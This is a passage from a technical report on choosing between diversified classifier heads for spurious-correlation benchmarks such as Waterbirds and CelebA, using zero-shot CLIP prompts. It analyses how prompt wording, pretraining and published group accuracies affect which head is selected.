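Meeting the condition does not guarantee good heads. Daniels and colleagues note that ordinary training meets it trivially, because two exact concepts have zero loss on the source data. Two copies of the background head also have zero loss there. Violating the condition does not always ruin the result either. Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on pictures that join a digit to a garment. The digits in the target data were picked at random, which puts the mix rate near 0.5. The better of the two networks still reached 94.8%, against 52.9% for ordinary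 training. A small weight on the penalty probably helps, since it lets the second network still agree with the first on some pictures.

To test the conditions, Daniels and colleagues varied the mix rate from 0.1 to 1 on six datasets with complete correlations. DivDis did best at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, and both got worse as the mix rate moved away from those values. ACE with a bound of 0.1 was the best method at a mix rate of 0.1. With a bound of 0.5, it was the best from 0.5 upwards but did poorly below that. ACE therefore replaces a fixed assumption about the mix rate with a bound that the user has to choose well. Daniels and colleagues suggest running ACE with several bounds and keeping the highest one that does not noticeably worsen the validation loss, though they set the cut-off for "noticeably" knowing the true mix rates.

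### How much depends on the target data and the pretrained network

Not all the evidence on DivDis and D-BAT comes from the developers of a competing method. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) also studied both methods (OOD means out-of-distribution, or unlike the source data). It assumed an oracle that always picks the best head, so its figures measure the quality of the best candidate but not how well a selector would choose.

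Their simplest task uses points on a square, with horizontal position as the intended concept and vertical position as the shortcut. The heads are straight-line boundaries, and the first head is fixed to the shortcut. At a mix rate of 0.5, the second head trained with the DivDis loss matches the intended concept exactly, while D-BAT's second head becomes the exact opposite of the shortcut and misclassifies the source data. At a mix rate of 1, D-BAT finds the intended concept, while the DivDis boundary runs diagonally, halfway between the two concepts. At a mix rate $r$ between these values, the DivDis boundary tilts away from the intended one by $\arctan\frac{2r-1}{r}$, which is 34° at $r = 0.75$.

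On composite pictures of digits and vehicles, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the mix rate moved away from a method's best value. Tuning the weight of the disagreement term did not recover the lost accuracy. The effect was much smaller on the hair-colour version of CelebA-CC. There, lowering the mix rate from 1 to 0.5 reduced D-BAT's average accuracy from 84.6% to 82.8% and raised that of DivDis, retrained one head at a time, from 84.8% to 86.1%. Both fell to about 74% at a mix rate of 0, where the target data contain no image that separates the concepts.

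The choice of network mattered more. Benoit and colleagues trained both methods on Waterbirds-CC with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. The table gives the worst-group accuracy of the better DivDis head and the second D-BAT network for five of these combinations.

| Network | Pretraining on ImageNet | DivDis | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| ResNet-50 | With labels | 70.5% | 67.7% |
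| ResNet-50 | Without labels (MoCo-v2) | 49.4% | 36.1% |
| Vision transformer | With labels | 22.7% | 57.2% |
| Vision transformer | Without labels (MAE) | 38.9% | 55.5% |

(The 70.5% is lower than the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues report for DivDis with a similar network. Benoit and colleagues switched off data augmentation and used a different copy of the dataset.)

No network was best everywhere. The vision transformer pretrained with labels failed with DivDis on Waterbirds-CC, yet it gave both methods their best results on Office-Home, a collection of pictures of 65 kinds of object in several visual styles. Accuracy on ImageNet did not predict which network would do best either. The best network can change even when only the target data changes. In an experiment with D-BAT on small photographs, a plain multilayer network reached 89.2% and a ResNet-18 56.7% on one set of target images,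 and on another set they reached 55.4% and 77.0%. The two architectures tend to learn different shortcuts, and D-BAT succeeded only when the target data consistently contradicted the shortcut its first network had learned.

Benoit and colleagues found that training more heads did not help on images. With the MoCo-v2 network, the best DivDis head on Waterbirds-CC stayed at about 50% when the number of heads rose from two to five, and results got worse with 64 heads. On a simpler, two-dimensional task, Lee and colleagues had trained 20 linear heads that together covered the whole range of boundaries that fit the source data.

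They also prove that diversity alone guarantees very little. For $N$ target images and two classes, there are $2N-1$ labellings such that any two agree on at most half of the images and none is more than 50% accurate. With 1,024 images, that allows 2,047 heads that differ this much, none better than chance. This is a worst case, and trained networks don't produce arbitrary labellings. But it means that the intended head has to come from the network's bias toward certain features, which pretraining largely shapes.

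### How cleanly the heads separate the two concepts

Worst-group accuracy describes only the head that relies on the bird. What the other head has learned also matters when choosing between them. Daniels and colleagues measured both heads on ordinary Waterbirds, whose source data include the 240 mismatched images. Both heads were trained on the bird labels alone.

| Method | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Worst-group accuracy (bird) |
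|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4% | 90.7 ± 1.1% | 70.9 ± 2.3% |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2% | 72.9 ± 1.3% | 67.7 ± 8.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4% | 68.7 ± 1.5% | 33.1 ± 23.4% |
| Standard training | 84.7 ± 2.9% | 63.1 ± 2.9% | 51.1 ± 10.2% |

Daniels and colleagues used labelled test data to decide which head to score as the bird head and which as the background head. A zero-shot rule would have to replace this step, so the first and last columns show the accuracy it would have if it always selected the correct head.

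ACE and DivDis have similar bird heads but very different background heads. Half of the Waterbirds test images are mismatched. If the second DivDis head classified every matched image correctly, its background accuracy of 72.9% would mean that it followed the background on only 46% of the mismatched images and the bird on the rest. The same calculation gives 81% for ACE. The second DivDis head therefore mixes the two concepts. Standard training seems to have produced two nearly identical heads that both mix the concepts, because a single head that classified the bird correctly in 98% of the matched images and 71% of the mismatched ones would score 84.5% for birds and 63.5% for backgrounds.

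Daniels and colleagues attribute the blending in DivDis to its loss, which does not reward confident outputs. ACE trains on hard labels, which pushes the boundary between classes into regions with few images. This favours clean heads over blends if the boundaries of human concepts also lie in such regions, which is an assumption about the data.

D-BAT's poor result should be read with some caution. Pagliardini and colleagues report 88.7% for D-BAT on Waterbirds, against 86.0% for standard training. They also weighted disagreement far less, between 0.0001 and 0.01 according to Daniels and colleagues, who used 0.15. D-BAT also depends on a clean first network. When Daniels and colleagues trained one network on background labels and the other on bird labels, D-BAT's bird accuracy rose to 89.6%.

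### What blended heads do to the choice

With exact heads, the disagreement set contains only the mismatched images. If the bird head is blended, the set loses the mismatched images on which that head predicts the background's class, and it gains any matched images that the head gets wrong. On the added images, the bird and background indicate the same class, so the disagreement reflects neither concept, and an accurate selector agrees with the background head.

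In the successful example, the selector is right on 95% of the 500 matched target images and 64% of the 500 mismatched ones. Here, a bird head that is right on 85% of the images replaces the exact one. That accuracy is close to the 87.6% average of the DivDis head on Waterbirds-CC. If the new head's errors fall evenly on the two halves and are independent of the selector's, it differs from an exact background head on 425 mismatched and 75 matched images. The selector agrees with the new head on 64% of the 425 (272 images) and 5% of the 75 (about 4). That is 276 out of 500, so $q$ drops from 0.64 to 0.55. The disagreement set still has 500 images, so its size does not reveal the drop.

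The rule still picks the bird head, but the selector must now be right on at least 58% of the mismatched images, compared with 50% for an exact bird head. A selector that is right on 55% of them would therefore reject this head.

Which images are misclassified matters as much as how many. The table adds a head that uses an unrelated feature that happens to fit the source labels, such as plumage colour. It correctly classifies all matched images and half of the mismatched ones, again independently of the selector.

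| Head | Right on matched images | Right on mismatched images | True accuracy | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact bird head | 500 | 500 | 100% | 0.795 |
| 85% head, errors only on mismatched images | 500 | 350 | 85% | 0.753 |
| Unrelated feature | 500 | 250 | 75% | 0.725 |
| 85% head, errors spread evenly | 425 | 425 | 85% | 0.707 |
| Exact background head | 500 | 0 | 50% | 0.655 |

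If the candidates are the evenly wrong bird head, the plumage head and the background head, the rule selects the plumage head, although the bird head is ten points more accurate. This happens because the selector is much more reliable on matched images. Each additional correct answer raises a head's expected number of agreements by $2\times0.95-1=0.90$ on a matched image, but by only 0.28 on a mismatched one. Compared with the plumage head, the bird head has 49 more expected agreements on the mismatched images and 67.5 fewer on the matched ones.

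Heads that fit the source data should make few errors on matched target images, because these look much like the source images. But a disagreement term can force such errors, for example when D-BAT runs on data with a mix rate below 1 or when ACE's bound is too high. Pagliardini and colleagues describe a related failure, which occurs when a network can tell target images from source images more easily than it can learn a second feature. If all the target photographs came from a different camera, for example, the second network could follow the background in source photographs and reverse it in target photographs, which satisfies D-BAT completely. On the target data, it would be right on every mismatched image and wrong on every matched one. The selector above would give this network an agreement score of 0.345, so the rule would keep the background head, and neither candidate is more than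 50% accurate.

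## Whether the class name expresses the intended concept

Even when the candidates include a perfect head, the selector can find it only if the prompt describes the right property. Suppose that, in Lee and colleagues' composite pictures of a digit and a vehicle, every 0 appears with a car and every 1 with a truck in the source data, while the target data also contain 0s with trucks and 1s with cars. Training yields one head that classifies the digit perfectly and another that classifies the vehicle perfectly.

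With the prompts "a photo of a car" and "a photo of a truck", a good selector classifies an image containing a zero and a truck as a truck. This agrees with the vehicle head, so the rule keeps that head. With "a photo of a zero" and "a photo of a one", the selector classifies the same image as a zero, and the rule keeps the digit head. The images, labels and heads are the same in both cases, but the prompts specify the intended concept, which the source labels do not.

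This needs a selector that can follow both pairs of prompts. Let $v$ be the share of mismatched pictures on which it picks the vehicle's class when the prompts name vehicles, and $d$ the share on which it picks the digit's class when they name digits. The wording controls the choice of head only if $v$ and $d$ both exceed 1/2. With $v=0.9$ and $d=0.4$, the rule keeps the vehicle head under either pair of prompts, so a correct choice under the vehicle prompts would not show that the wording had any effect. Prompts that name both properties, such as "a zero and a car", do not indicate which head to keep, because a zero with a truck matches half of each prompt.

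An, Zhu and colleagues (2023) measured something close to this ability in *PerceptionCLIP*. They altered a random half of ImageNet's images, for instance by blurring them or adding fog, and used prompts to have CLIP classify each image as altered or not. Accuracy averaged about 74% across 13 kinds of alteration, compared with 50% for guessing. With one of their two scoring methods, it ranged from 57% for brightness to 89% for fog. So a prompt can direct CLIP to a property other than the main object, but this works better for some properties than others.

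### "Waterbird" and "landbird"

The Waterbirds class names have the same defect as "a zero and a car". "Waterbird" means a kind of bird, but the word also contains the name of the background, water. A poor zero-shot result on Waterbirds may therefore come partly from the wording and not only from a general reliance on backgrounds.

One remedy is to state the background in every prompt. For a bird over the sea, "a landbird on water" and "a waterbird on water" describe the background equally well, so only the bird should determine which prompt fits better. An and colleagues first use CLIP to estimate how probable each background is for the image. They then use it to score the classes with each background in the prompt, weighting the scores by those estimates.

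They report worst-group accuracies without naming the groups, but the groups can be identified from the percentages. For example, 16.07% is 9 out of 56, and the original training set has 56 waterbirds on land. All twelve of their Waterbirds figures match a training group in this way, and the group sizes and average accuracies rule out all but one group for each figure. The table shows the counts calculated from these percentages. ViT stands for vision transformer.

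| CLIP model | Class name only | "On land" or "on water" added | Longer list of backgrounds added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 9 of 56 waterbirds on land (16%) | 9 of 56 waterbirds on land (16%) | 20 of 56 waterbirds on land (36%) |
| ViT-B/32 | 87 of 184 landbirds on water (47%) | 37 of 56 waterbirds on land (66%) | 111 of 184 landbirds on water (60%) |
| ViT-B/16 | 15 of 56 waterbirds on land (27%) | 9 of 56 waterbirds on land (16%) | 23 of 56 waterbirds on land (41%) |
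| ViT-L/14 | 25 of 56 waterbirds on land (45%) | 475 of 1,057 waterbirds on water (45%) | 646 of 1,057 waterbirds on water (61%) |

If accuracy in the worst group is above 50%, it is above 50% in both mismatched groups too, so the rule is sure to prefer an exact bird head to an exact background head. No model meets this condition with the class names alone. ViT-B/32 meets it with the short background phrases, and both ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 meet it with the longer list. The condition is stricter than it needs to be because it includes groups where the two heads agree, such as waterbirds on water, which becomes the worst group for ViT-L/14 in the last row. The counts out of 56 are also small, and the difference between 27% and 16% is six images.

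Other attempts to name the background went worse. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the plain class prompts with four prompts of the form "a photo of a landbird in water". Worst-group accuracy rose from 35.4% to 49.8% for ResNet-50 and from 41.4% to 43.5% for ViT-B/32, but fell from 31.9% to 10.4% for ViT-L/14 and from 50.3% to 5.8% for ALIGN, another vision-language model. One possible reason for the drops is that "a landbird in water" and "a waterbird in land" have almost the same parts, so a text encoder that is insensitive to word order would give them similar vectors.

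Small changes in wording also matter. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues ran the two-step method of An and colleagues on ViT-B/32 with two phrasings of the background prompt. Worst-group accuracy was 23.4% with the bare description of the background and 59.8% with "A photo with a spurious feature," in front of it. This difference would be hard to predict without labels. An and colleagues list sensitivity to wording as a limitation and regard it as a problem with CLIP itself.

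### Species names

Another remedy is to drop the word "waterbird" and list the species in each class. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) uses such lists as its Waterbirds prompts, with black-footed albatross, crested auklet, herring gull and others for the waterbirds. Few of these names refer to land or water.

*CHiLS* (Novack, McAuley and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a general method. It replaces each class with its subclasses, multiplies each subclass's probability by that of its parent class, and outputs the parent of the subclass with the highest product. Accuracy improved most for classes with coarse names. On CIFAR20, which has classes as vague as "large man-made outdoor things", accuracy rose from 59.6% to 85.3% with the true subclass names, but only to 65.0% with subclasses proposed by GPT-3. The paper does not test Waterbirds, and these are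 average accuracies, so the gain on images where the heads disagree is unknown.

A class name may not express the whole of the intended concept. In *Embracing Diversity*, Moayeri, Rabbat and colleagues (2024) found that a single class name works badly for unusual members of the class. CLIP recognised 84.5% of typical foxes but 52.0% of Arctic foxes, and 97.3% of typical pears but 45.2% of peeled ones. A duck in a bamboo forest is unusual in much the same way, and with exact heads the disagreement set contains only such pictures. Moayeri and colleagues also explain that averaging the vectors of several texts per class gives a single vector that mostly describes the typical case. Their method instead scores a class by the 16 texts closest to the image, so that a match with a few texts is enough.

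CLIP's predictions can still depend on habitat when the class names are species names. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) lists the concepts that contribute most to CLIP's prediction of each class. For Brandt's cormorant, they include "a seabird" and "a long, curved bill", but also "built out into the water" and "a large, underwater structure". For the American goldfinch, most of the listed concepts concern plumage and size.

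In ordinary photographs this association is useful. *Leveraging Habitat Information for Fine-grained Bird Identification* (2023) added habitat to written descriptions of bird species and beat the class names alone by 2.73 percentage points. On Waterbirds, whose images show birds pasted onto arbitrary backgrounds, the same addition would probably strengthen the shortcut. So a wording that works well on natural bird photographs may work badly for choosing between heads.

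More exact names are not always better either, since they help only if they appeared in the model's training data. *Prompting Scientific Names for Zero-Shot Species Recognition* (2023) found that common names gave much higher accuracy than scientific names for every type of organism except plants. It attributes the exception to internet captions, which contain the scientific names of plants more often than those of other organisms.

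Whoever draws up the species list may also make mistakes. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) sorts the species in the bird collection behind Waterbirds into water birds and land birds, and lists the Eastern towhee, a large sparrow of thickets and woodland edges, as a water bird. If the source labels contained the same mistake, a correct species list would contradict them on every towhee. The bird head would then lose a few votes, but hardly enough to change the outcome.

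### Blond hair and its opposite

"Blond hair" names the intended concept in CelebA without naming the shortcut, gender. The results are much better than on Waterbirds. With the classes worded as "blond hair" and "dark hair", An and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of at least 62.0% for their four models. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report between 69.7% and 78.9% for three CLIP models. Accuracy is then above 50% in every group, so the rule would select an exact hair head over an exact gender head. The wording is surely not the whole reason for the better results, since the two tasks differ in many other ways.

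The opposite class is harder to word. The CelebA label is "not blond", which includes people with grey, white, red or no hair. "Dark hair" leaves them out, and an image of a white-haired woman may well be closer to "blond hair". In the completely correlated version of the task, nearly all disagreements involve women who are not blond, so these errors would affect the votes that decide between the heads. "Not blond" covers the whole class, but it contains the word "blond", and a text encoder may place it close to the prompt it should oppose. Listing the other hair colours, as with the bird species, would avoid both problems.

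Even the spelling of the class name could introduce the shortcut, because "blonde" is traditionally the feminine form. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues write "blonde" and An and colleagues write "blond", but their experiments differ in too many other respects to isolate the effect of spelling.

When An and colleagues added gender to the prompts, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.9% to 80.4% for ResNet-50 but fell from 77.4% to 74.3% for ViT-L/14. These changes may not affect the choice of head, because a hair head and a gender head agree on dark-haired men, whom Hasanebrahimi and colleagues identify as the worst group.

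Some classes in CelebA-CC have no good name. One is "attractive", with smiling as the shortcut. The word gives no visual criterion, and caption writers may use it more often for smiling faces. A selector that chose the smile head for this class might be following ordinary usage.

### The template around the name

The class name can also stay the same while the rest of the sentence changes. In *SAGE*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 80 templates on five models. Without using labels, their method picks the template for each image that produces the largest gap between the highest and lowest class similarity. The table gives averages over the five models.

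| Template | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard zero-shot | 84.1% | 36.7% | 81.1% | 75.3% |
| All 80, averaged | 89.7% | 36.2% | 80.2% | 73.2% |
| One at random | 87.8% | 40.1% | 79.8% | 74.9% |
| Largest gap, per image | 88.9% | 44.9% | 83.4% | 80.6% |

On Waterbirds, averaging all 80 templates raises average accuracy by more than five points but does not improve worst-group accuracy. For ViT-B/32, average accuracy rose from 80.4% to 92.7%, while worst-group accuracy fell from 27.5% to 23.5%. Someone who chose the template by its average accuracy would have chosen badly for this purpose.

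Ye and colleagues favor the largest gap between the two classes' similarities because, they argue, a template tied to the shortcut makes those similarities nearly equal. This need not hold, since a template that tied "landbird" strongly to forests should produce a wide gap in favor of "landbird" for a duck in a forest.

The method did raise worst-group accuracy on average, but with ResNet-50 on Waterbirds it did worse than averaging all 80 templates (41.3% against 48.4%).

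### Ambiguous names

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for class names that match the wrong images. They split CLIP's image vectors into thousands of components, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as a colour or a kind of object. For each ImageNet class, they estimated how much each component normally adds to the similarity between the class's name and its own images. Then they took images from outside the class that scored high for its name, flagged any component that contributed more than three standard deviations above its normal level, and inspected the flagged components by hand.

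The search found more than 220 failures. In 76, the class name had several meanings, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. Another 78 involved compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", 21 involved text inside the image, and 57 involved spurious visual cues. Since the search looked only for failures, these counts don't show how often a name misleads CLIP.

An ambiguous class name harms the choice of head only when its other meaning coincides with the shortcut. For example, if a source set shows cranes (the birds) in harbours and storks in meadows, a target image of a stork in front of loading cranes matches the prompt "crane" because of the machines, and the selector favours the head that relies on the background. "Waterbird" has the same problem because its first part, "water", also describes the background that serves as the shortcut.

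Dreyer and colleagues then compared text prompts with linear classifiers trained on labelled image vectors, using the AUC for separating true members of a class from the misleading images. The prompts were more robust to spurious cues, which in this test also included 50 artefacts known from earlier work, but did significantly worse on ambiguous names and on text in images. Labelled examples of the bird make clear which crane is meant, while the name helps when a dataset's images all share an irrelevant cue. This is encouraging for the rule because its heads learn from labels and its selector uses names.

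Better wording fixed only some of the failures. Combining a longer class description with templates raised the AUC by 0.151 for names with several meanings and by 0.055 for compound nouns. For spurious cues, the change was −0.005, with a standard error of 0.012. So "crane, a long-legged bird" may fix a failure caused by the ambiguity of "crane", but a fuller description will probably not help if the selector fails because CLIP associates the right concept with the wrong background.

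### Text inside the image

Text written in an image is a particular risk because the same word can describe both the intended concept and the shortcut. For example, every smiling face in the source data might have "HAPPY" written across the picture, and every sad face "SAD". One head could then learn to classify by expression and another by lettering. If some smiling faces in the target data carry the word "SAD", they match the obvious prompt "a happy face" by their expression and "a sad face" by their lettering.

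CLIP responds to text in images, presumably because captions often repeat the words that appear in a picture. If the letters are large and clear, the selector may agree with the text-reading head on most images where the heads disagree. This ability helps in the digit example, because the prompts "zero" and "one" require the selector to read.

Prompts such as "a person smiling" and "a person frowning" avoid the written words but are still close in meaning. Dreyer and colleagues' results give this some support. Templates and longer descriptions together raised the AUC on text in images by 0.117, which they attribute to the longer prompt diluting the effect of a short written word. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 21 cases.

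### Rewording as supervision

One objection to all these remedies is that they reintroduce human supervision. Choosing between two heads is a single yes-or-no decision, and someone who keeps trying new wordings until their preferred head wins has made that decision themselves. This can take only a few attempts. If each wording were equally likely to favour either head, independently of the others, five wordings would produce at least one win for each head 94% of the time.

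To write a prompt that states the background, a person must already know what the shortcut is, which a class name doesn't require. *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (2023) criticizes prompts that name the group on similar grounds, because they need annotation of the spurious feature. Someone who knows that the background is the shortcut could also look at a few pictures on which the heads disagree and pick the bird head directly.

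Choosing heads with a few words instead of labels saves little work on these benchmarks, because one to four labels were enough for DivDis. Labelling four bird images takes no longer than thinking up a good prompt. The saving is larger where only an expert can label the images, as with chest X-rays, or where someone has to choose heads for hundreds of tasks whose class names already exist.

Whether a prompt is a disguised label depends on when it was written. A class name that comes with the dataset, or a description taken from the labellers' instructions, records the intended concept before anyone has seen the heads. It is still human supervision, but nobody could have worded it to favour a particular head. If someone writes a new prompt after seeing which head each wording selects, the prompt is evidence of that person's preference, and labelling a few of the disputed images would be a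 more honest way to record it.

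## How zero-shot models behave where the heads disagree

On Waterbirds, the rule's choice depends on how accurately the selector classifies landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Most published evaluations report only average and worst-group accuracy, often without naming the worst group, so the calculation may give only a condition for the choice rather than a definite answer. None of the evaluations below involved choosing between trained heads, so the selection outcomes are calculated on the assumption of exact heads.

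### Published accuracies on Waterbirds

Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, tested three sizes of OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, on the 5,794 test images with the prompt "A photo of a [class]". Wu and Cai (2025), in *SegDebias*, tested OpenAI's original CLIP with "A photo of a waterbird" and "A photo of a landbird". Ye and colleagues give test-set figures for five models, with prompts such as "a photo of a landbird". Two older measurements come from Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti (2024), in *FairerCLIP*. Wu and Cai report the same figures as *FairerCLIP* for ViT-L/14, so the table lists that row once.

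| Evaluation | Model | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeo and colleagues | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 49.7% | 72.1% |
| Yeo and colleagues | OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 44.5% | 72.3% |
| Yeo and colleagues | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 50.3% | 69.5% |
| Wu and Cai | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 25.8% | 79.8% |
| Wu and Cai | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 41.5% | 69.1% |
| Ye and colleagues | CLIP ResNet-50 | 41.0% | 88.7% |
| Ye and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.5% | 80.4% |
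| Ye and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.6% | 88.6% |
| Ye and colleagues | ALIGN | 50.0% | 72.3% |
| Ye and colleagues | AltCLIP | 37.2% | 90.3% |
| Dehdashtian and colleagues | CLIP ResNet-50 | 39.6% | 77.3% |
| Dehdashtian and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 45.3% | 84.4% |

The evaluations report different results for nominally the same model. ViT-L/14 has a worst-group accuracy of 45.3% in one and 27.6% in another, and ViT-B/32 has 41.5% and 27.5%. Small differences in prompts, image processing or the copy of the dataset may explain this, and a name like ViT-L/14 can also refer to more than one set of trained weights. A published figure is therefore a poor substitute for testing the actual selector.

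### Which images the averages count

Averages weighted by the original training shares, where only 5% of images are mismatched, are much less informative about $q$ than averages over the evenly split test set. Papers do not always state which average they report, but readers can sometimes infer it from the numbers.

Each of the two waterbird groups makes up 11.1% of the test set, and the landbird groups are larger. If a classifier is right on only 13.2% of its worst group, it loses at least 0.111 × 86.8 = 9.6 points there, so its test-set average can't exceed 90.4%. Dehdashtian and colleagues report an average of 94.6% for such a classifier, a linear layer trained on ResNet-50 features. Their Waterbirds averages must therefore be reweighted, presumably including the zero-shot ones in the same table. The same calculation shows reweighting in two other papers. Ye and colleagues report an average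 of 92.7% with 23.5% in the worst group, which would limit a test-set average to 91.5%. Wu and Cai's main table has an average of 97.6% with 65.9% in the worst group, which would limit it to 96.2%. Wu and Cai's figures for ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 come from a separate table and are consistent with either weighting. Nothing in Yeo and colleagues' table conflicts with the test-set shares, so theirs are probably plain averages over the test images.

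Whether the sufficient condition applies depends on how the average is weighted. Ye and colleagues report an average of 88.7% for ResNet-50. If this were a test-set average, it would be well above the 75% threshold, and $q$ would be at least 77%. But it is a training-weighted average, for which the threshold is 97.5%, and a model could reach 88.7% while misclassifying every mismatched image. None of the reweighted averages is close to 97.5%.

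Wu and Cai's ViT-B/16 is the only case where the outcome depends entirely on how the average accuracy was computed. If its 79.8% is a test-set average, $q$ is at least 0.596 and plain agreement picks the bird head, despite the model's worst-group accuracy of 25.8%. If the average is reweighted, it does not guarantee either result.

The OpenCLIP averages all fall short of 75%, but one can still get further with them. On an evenly split test set, the average $a$ is midway between the accuracy on matched images, $m$, and $q$. So

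$$q=2a-m.$$

For ViT-H/14, accuracy is above 50% even in the worst group, so plain and balanced agreement both pick the better head. For ViT-B/16, accuracy is at least 49.7% in every group, so $q$ is too, and at worst the two heads nearly tie. For ViT-L/14, $q$ is $1.446-m$, so plain agreement fails only if the model gets more than 94.6% of the matched images right.

The reweighted averages reveal little about $q$, but they are useful for estimating $m$ because matched images make up 95% of their weight. They imply that $m$ is between 84% and 92% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. If $m$ is similar for OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, the rule picks the bird head with all three OpenCLIP models, though perhaps by a tiny margin for ViT-B/16.

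### When a worst group below 50% is harmless

Most of the worst-group accuracies in the table are below 50%. It would be natural to conclude that the rule fails with these models, but the two disagreement cells differ in size, with 466 landbirds on water and only 133 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds-CC target data. With accuracy $u$ on the first group and $w$ on the second,

$$q=0.778\,u+0.222\,w.$$

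Under plain agreement, a selector that misclassifies every waterbird on land still picks the bird head if it is right on more than 64.3% of the landbirds on water. If it is right on fewer than 35.7% of the landbirds on water, it doesn't pick the bird head, even with perfect accuracy on the waterbirds on land.

So it matters which group is worst. The counts recovered earlier from An and colleagues' percentages show which it is for four CLIP models with plain class names. The table shows the accuracy each model would need on the other mismatched group for the rule to pick the bird head. The worst group is unknown for Ye and colleagues' model, so the table gives both possibilities.

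| Model | Worst group | Accuracy there | Needed on the other group, plain agreement | Needed, balanced agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (An and colleagues) | Waterbirds on land | 16.1% | 59.7% | 83.9% |
| ViT-B/16 (An and colleagues) | Waterbirds on land | 26.8% | 56.6% | 73.2% |
| ViT-L/14 (An and colleagues) | Waterbirds on land | 44.6% | 51.5% | 55.4% |
| ViT-B/32 (An and colleagues) | Landbirds on water | 47.3% | 59.5% | 52.7% |
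| ViT-L/14 (Ye and colleagues) | If waterbirds on land | 27.6% | 56.4% | 72.4% |
| ViT-L/14 (Ye and colleagues) | If landbirds on water | 27.6% | Impossible | 72.4% |

Where waterbirds on land are the worst group, plain agreement keeps the bird head if the zero-shot model reaches 50% to 60% accuracy on landbirds on water, which a mediocre selector could manage. Balanced agreement requires considerably higher accuracy. Suppose the last model is right on 27.6% of the waterbirds on land and 60% of the landbirds on water. Then $q$ is 0.528 and plain agreement keeps the bird head, but the balanced score is 0.438 and balanced agreement keeps the background head. As with the earlier selector that leaned to "landbird", plain agreement is right only because there are more landbirds.

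### Blond hair and gender

On CelebA, Ye and colleagues report zero-shot worst-group accuracies between 68.9% and 80.2% for the same five models. Dehdashtian and colleagues report 72.8% for ViT-L/14 and 75.9% for ResNet-50. Wu and Cai repeat the ViT-L/14 figure and give the prompts as "A photo of a celebrity with blond hair" and the same phrase with "dark hair". As in the earlier CelebA results, every group is above 50%, so both forms of agreement pick the hair head. At a mix rate of 0.5, the heads' plain agreement scores differ by at least 0.19.

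Blond men make up 1% of the target images and dark-haired women 49%, so plain agreement hardly depends on the men. A selector that misclassified every blond man would need only 51.0% accuracy on the women to choose the right head.

Yeo and colleagues left CelebA out of their own tests because they found no significant bias in zero-shot CLIP there, but they did find gender bias when they tested the OpenCLIP models on generated pictures of men and women at work. With ViT-B/16, accuracy for the two genders differed by 16.3 percentage points on average across occupations. In the ten occupations with the largest differences, the average gap was 74.0 points, so accuracy for the less favoured gender averaged at most 26%. Lawyer, chief executive and security guard were among the most biased occupations, and all three were classified more accurately when the person was a man. If every lawyer in a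 source set were a man, and the alternative class contained only women, this selector's predictions would probably match the gender head's on most female lawyers.

### A score for the object and a score for the background

A simple model explains how one selector can be accurate on average and still choose the wrong head. Let $y$ be $+1$ for a landbird and $-1$ for a waterbird, and let $z$ be $+1$ for a land background and $-1$ for water. Suppose that the similarity to the landbird prompt minus the similarity to the waterbird prompt is

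$$g=a\,y+b\,z+c+\text{noise}.$$

Here $a$ is the weight on the object, $b$ the weight on the background, and $c$ a constant bias towards "landbird". The selector outputs "landbird" when $g$ is positive.

Leave $c$ at zero for the moment. On a matched image, bird and background push the same way, with a combined strength of $a+b$. On a mismatched image they oppose each other, and what remains in favour of the correct class is $a-b$. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 1, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

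$$m=\Phi(a+b),\qquad q=\Phi(a-b).$$

The rule fails when $b$ exceeds $a$. A larger $b$ also raises $m$, so overall accuracy can hide the problem. The failing selector from the earlier worked example, with $m=0.95$ and $q=0.42$, has $a=0.72$ and $b=0.92$. It would be right on 92% of images in data with the original training shares. The successful selector, with the same $m$ and $q=0.64$, has $a=1.00$ and $b=0.64$.

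Real selectors may be close to the boundary. For OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, the published figures are consistent with $q$ as low as 50.3%, with $m$ at 88.7%, though the true $q$ may be higher. At that lower limit, $a$ would be 0.61 and $b$ would be 0.60, so a background would count almost as much as a bird.

When $c$ is not zero, accuracy is $\Phi(a-b+c)$ on landbirds on water and $\Phi(a-b-c)$ on waterbirds on land. These two accuracies add up to more than 1 exactly when $a$ exceeds $b$, whatever the value of $c$. So in this model, balanced agreement picks the bird head exactly when the selector gives the bird more weight than the background. Plain agreement can pick either head, since a large $c$ raises accuracy in one cell and lowers it in the other, and the larger cell decides the result. The selector with 60% and 27.6% in the previous example has $a-b=-0.17$ and $c=0.42$, so plain agreement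 picks the bird head only because the selector leans towards "landbird".

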